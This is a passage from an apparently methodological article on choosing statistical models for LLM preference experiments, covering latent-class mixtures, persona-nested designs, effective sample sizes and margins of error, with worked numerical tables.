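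Even a bound without this flaw would assume that the same population answers every question. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) states the equivalent assumption for people, that each person's choices and valuations reflect one underlying preference with noise added. If a question about prices elicits different personas than a question about choices, each persona can be consistent while their combined answers to the two questions disagree.

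A company that asks a model which sales lead to call first, and separately how much each lead is worth, can still get contradictory advice, whether the answers come from one subject or several personas. To show a reversal within one subject, a researcher has to ask for the choice and both prices in one conversation, vary the order of the questions, and check whether earlier answers change later ones.

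### Choosing a statistical model

The choice of a statistical model should follow from what the researcher wants to know:

| Model | Suitable question | Data needed | Independent unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subject with noise | What will this system choose when it gets this prompt? | Repeated fresh conversations | The answer |
| Latent classes | Do the conversations fall into types with different tastes? | Several linked answers per conversation | The conversation |
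| Personas as subjects | What would a population of such personas choose? | Many personas, with repeated draws from each | The persona |

Treating the model as one subject with noise is enough for forecasting a deployed system. The researcher fits one set of utilities and treats every fresh answer as independent. Even if a mixture of personas produced the answers, the predicted share for a given prompt is still correct. But the fitted utilities may not describe any persona in the mixture, just as the average preferences of people who want a short commute and people who want a low price need not resemble those of either group.

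A latent-class model assumes a small number of types that the researcher doesn't observe. Type k makes up a share πₖ of the conversations and has its own choice probabilities. The probability of a sequence of answers a₁, a₂, …, aₙ in one conversation is

Σₖ πₖ · Pₖ(a₁) · Pₖ(a₂) ⋯ Pₖ(aₙ).

The products inside the sum let a researcher tell the types apart because they link answers from the same conversation. With one answer per conversation, a researcher can estimate only the average of the types' probabilities, and can separate the types only by assuming a particular formula for their choices. Chawla and colleagues' mixtures of Luce rules depend on such a formula.

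Counting parameters shows how many linked questions are needed to tell two types apart. With two yes-or-no questions, there are five parameters: the share of one type and four answer probabilities. The data provide only three independent values, since the shares of the four possible answer pairs sum to 1. With three questions, there are seven parameters and seven independent values, so three is the minimum. *Mixture Choice Data* (Dardanoni, Manzini and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that, for groups of people, suitable data on how choices from different menus go together reveal both the preferences in the group and differences in how its members think, including random satisficing thresholds. Asking each question in a fresh context deliberately removes these links between answers.

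The latent-class formula treats answers as independent once the type is known. If the model copies its earlier answers, the estimates may show stable types that don't exist, so the researcher should check for copying first. The standard errors should also be based on the number of conversations, not the number of answers. With 200 conversations of ten questions each, the margin of error for a type that makes up half of the conversations is at least ±7 percentage points, however clearly the ten answers identify the type. Treating all 2,000 answers as independent would give ±2 points.

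If the researcher assigns the personas, the types are known and repeated draws are nested inside each persona. A simple model for a choice between apartments A and B is

log-odds of A for persona i = μ + bᵢ,

where μ is the general tendency and bᵢ is persona i's departure from it. Let ρ be the share of the total variance that comes from differences between personas. With n draws from each of m personas, the answers are worth about

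mn / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. When a persona nearly always repeats its answer and the personas disagree with one another, ρ is close to 1, and extra draws add almost nothing. These are the figures for 100 personas with 50 draws each, when A's overall share is one half:

| ρ | Equivalent independent answers | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | ±1.4 points |
| 0.5 | 196 | ±7.0 points |
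| 0.9 | 111 | ±9.3 points |
| 1 | 100 | ±9.8 points |

The margins apply to the population from which the researcher drew the personas. If only these 100 personas matter, differences between them are no longer a source of error. With ρ at 0.9, the margin then falls to ±0.4 points, compared with the ±1.4 points an analyst would get by ignoring the personas. Accounting for nesting therefore widens the interval for the population but narrows it for these 100 personas, using the same data.

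*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) uses such a nested design, giving GPT-5-mini 1,000 personas and 15 questions and repeating each combination three times in separate calls, for 45,000 responses. If ρ were 0.9 for one of the questions, its 3,000 answers would be worth about 1,070 independent ones. The second and third draws would therefore hardly improve the estimate for the population, but they are needed to separate differences between personas from noise within each persona. An analyst who averages over the 15 questions should also cluster the errors by persona, because a persona that favours cheap options in one question may do so in the others.

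A correct standard error does not show whether the personas resemble real people. In Jang and colleagues' survey simulation, the error of 0.46 came mainly from how GPT-4o answered as each persona, so increasing the number of personas from 100 to 10,000 would have made the shares more precise but left most of the error. Only a comparison with human answers can measure that error, so a simulation of people needs enough real respondents for the comparison as well as enough personas to make its own shares precise.
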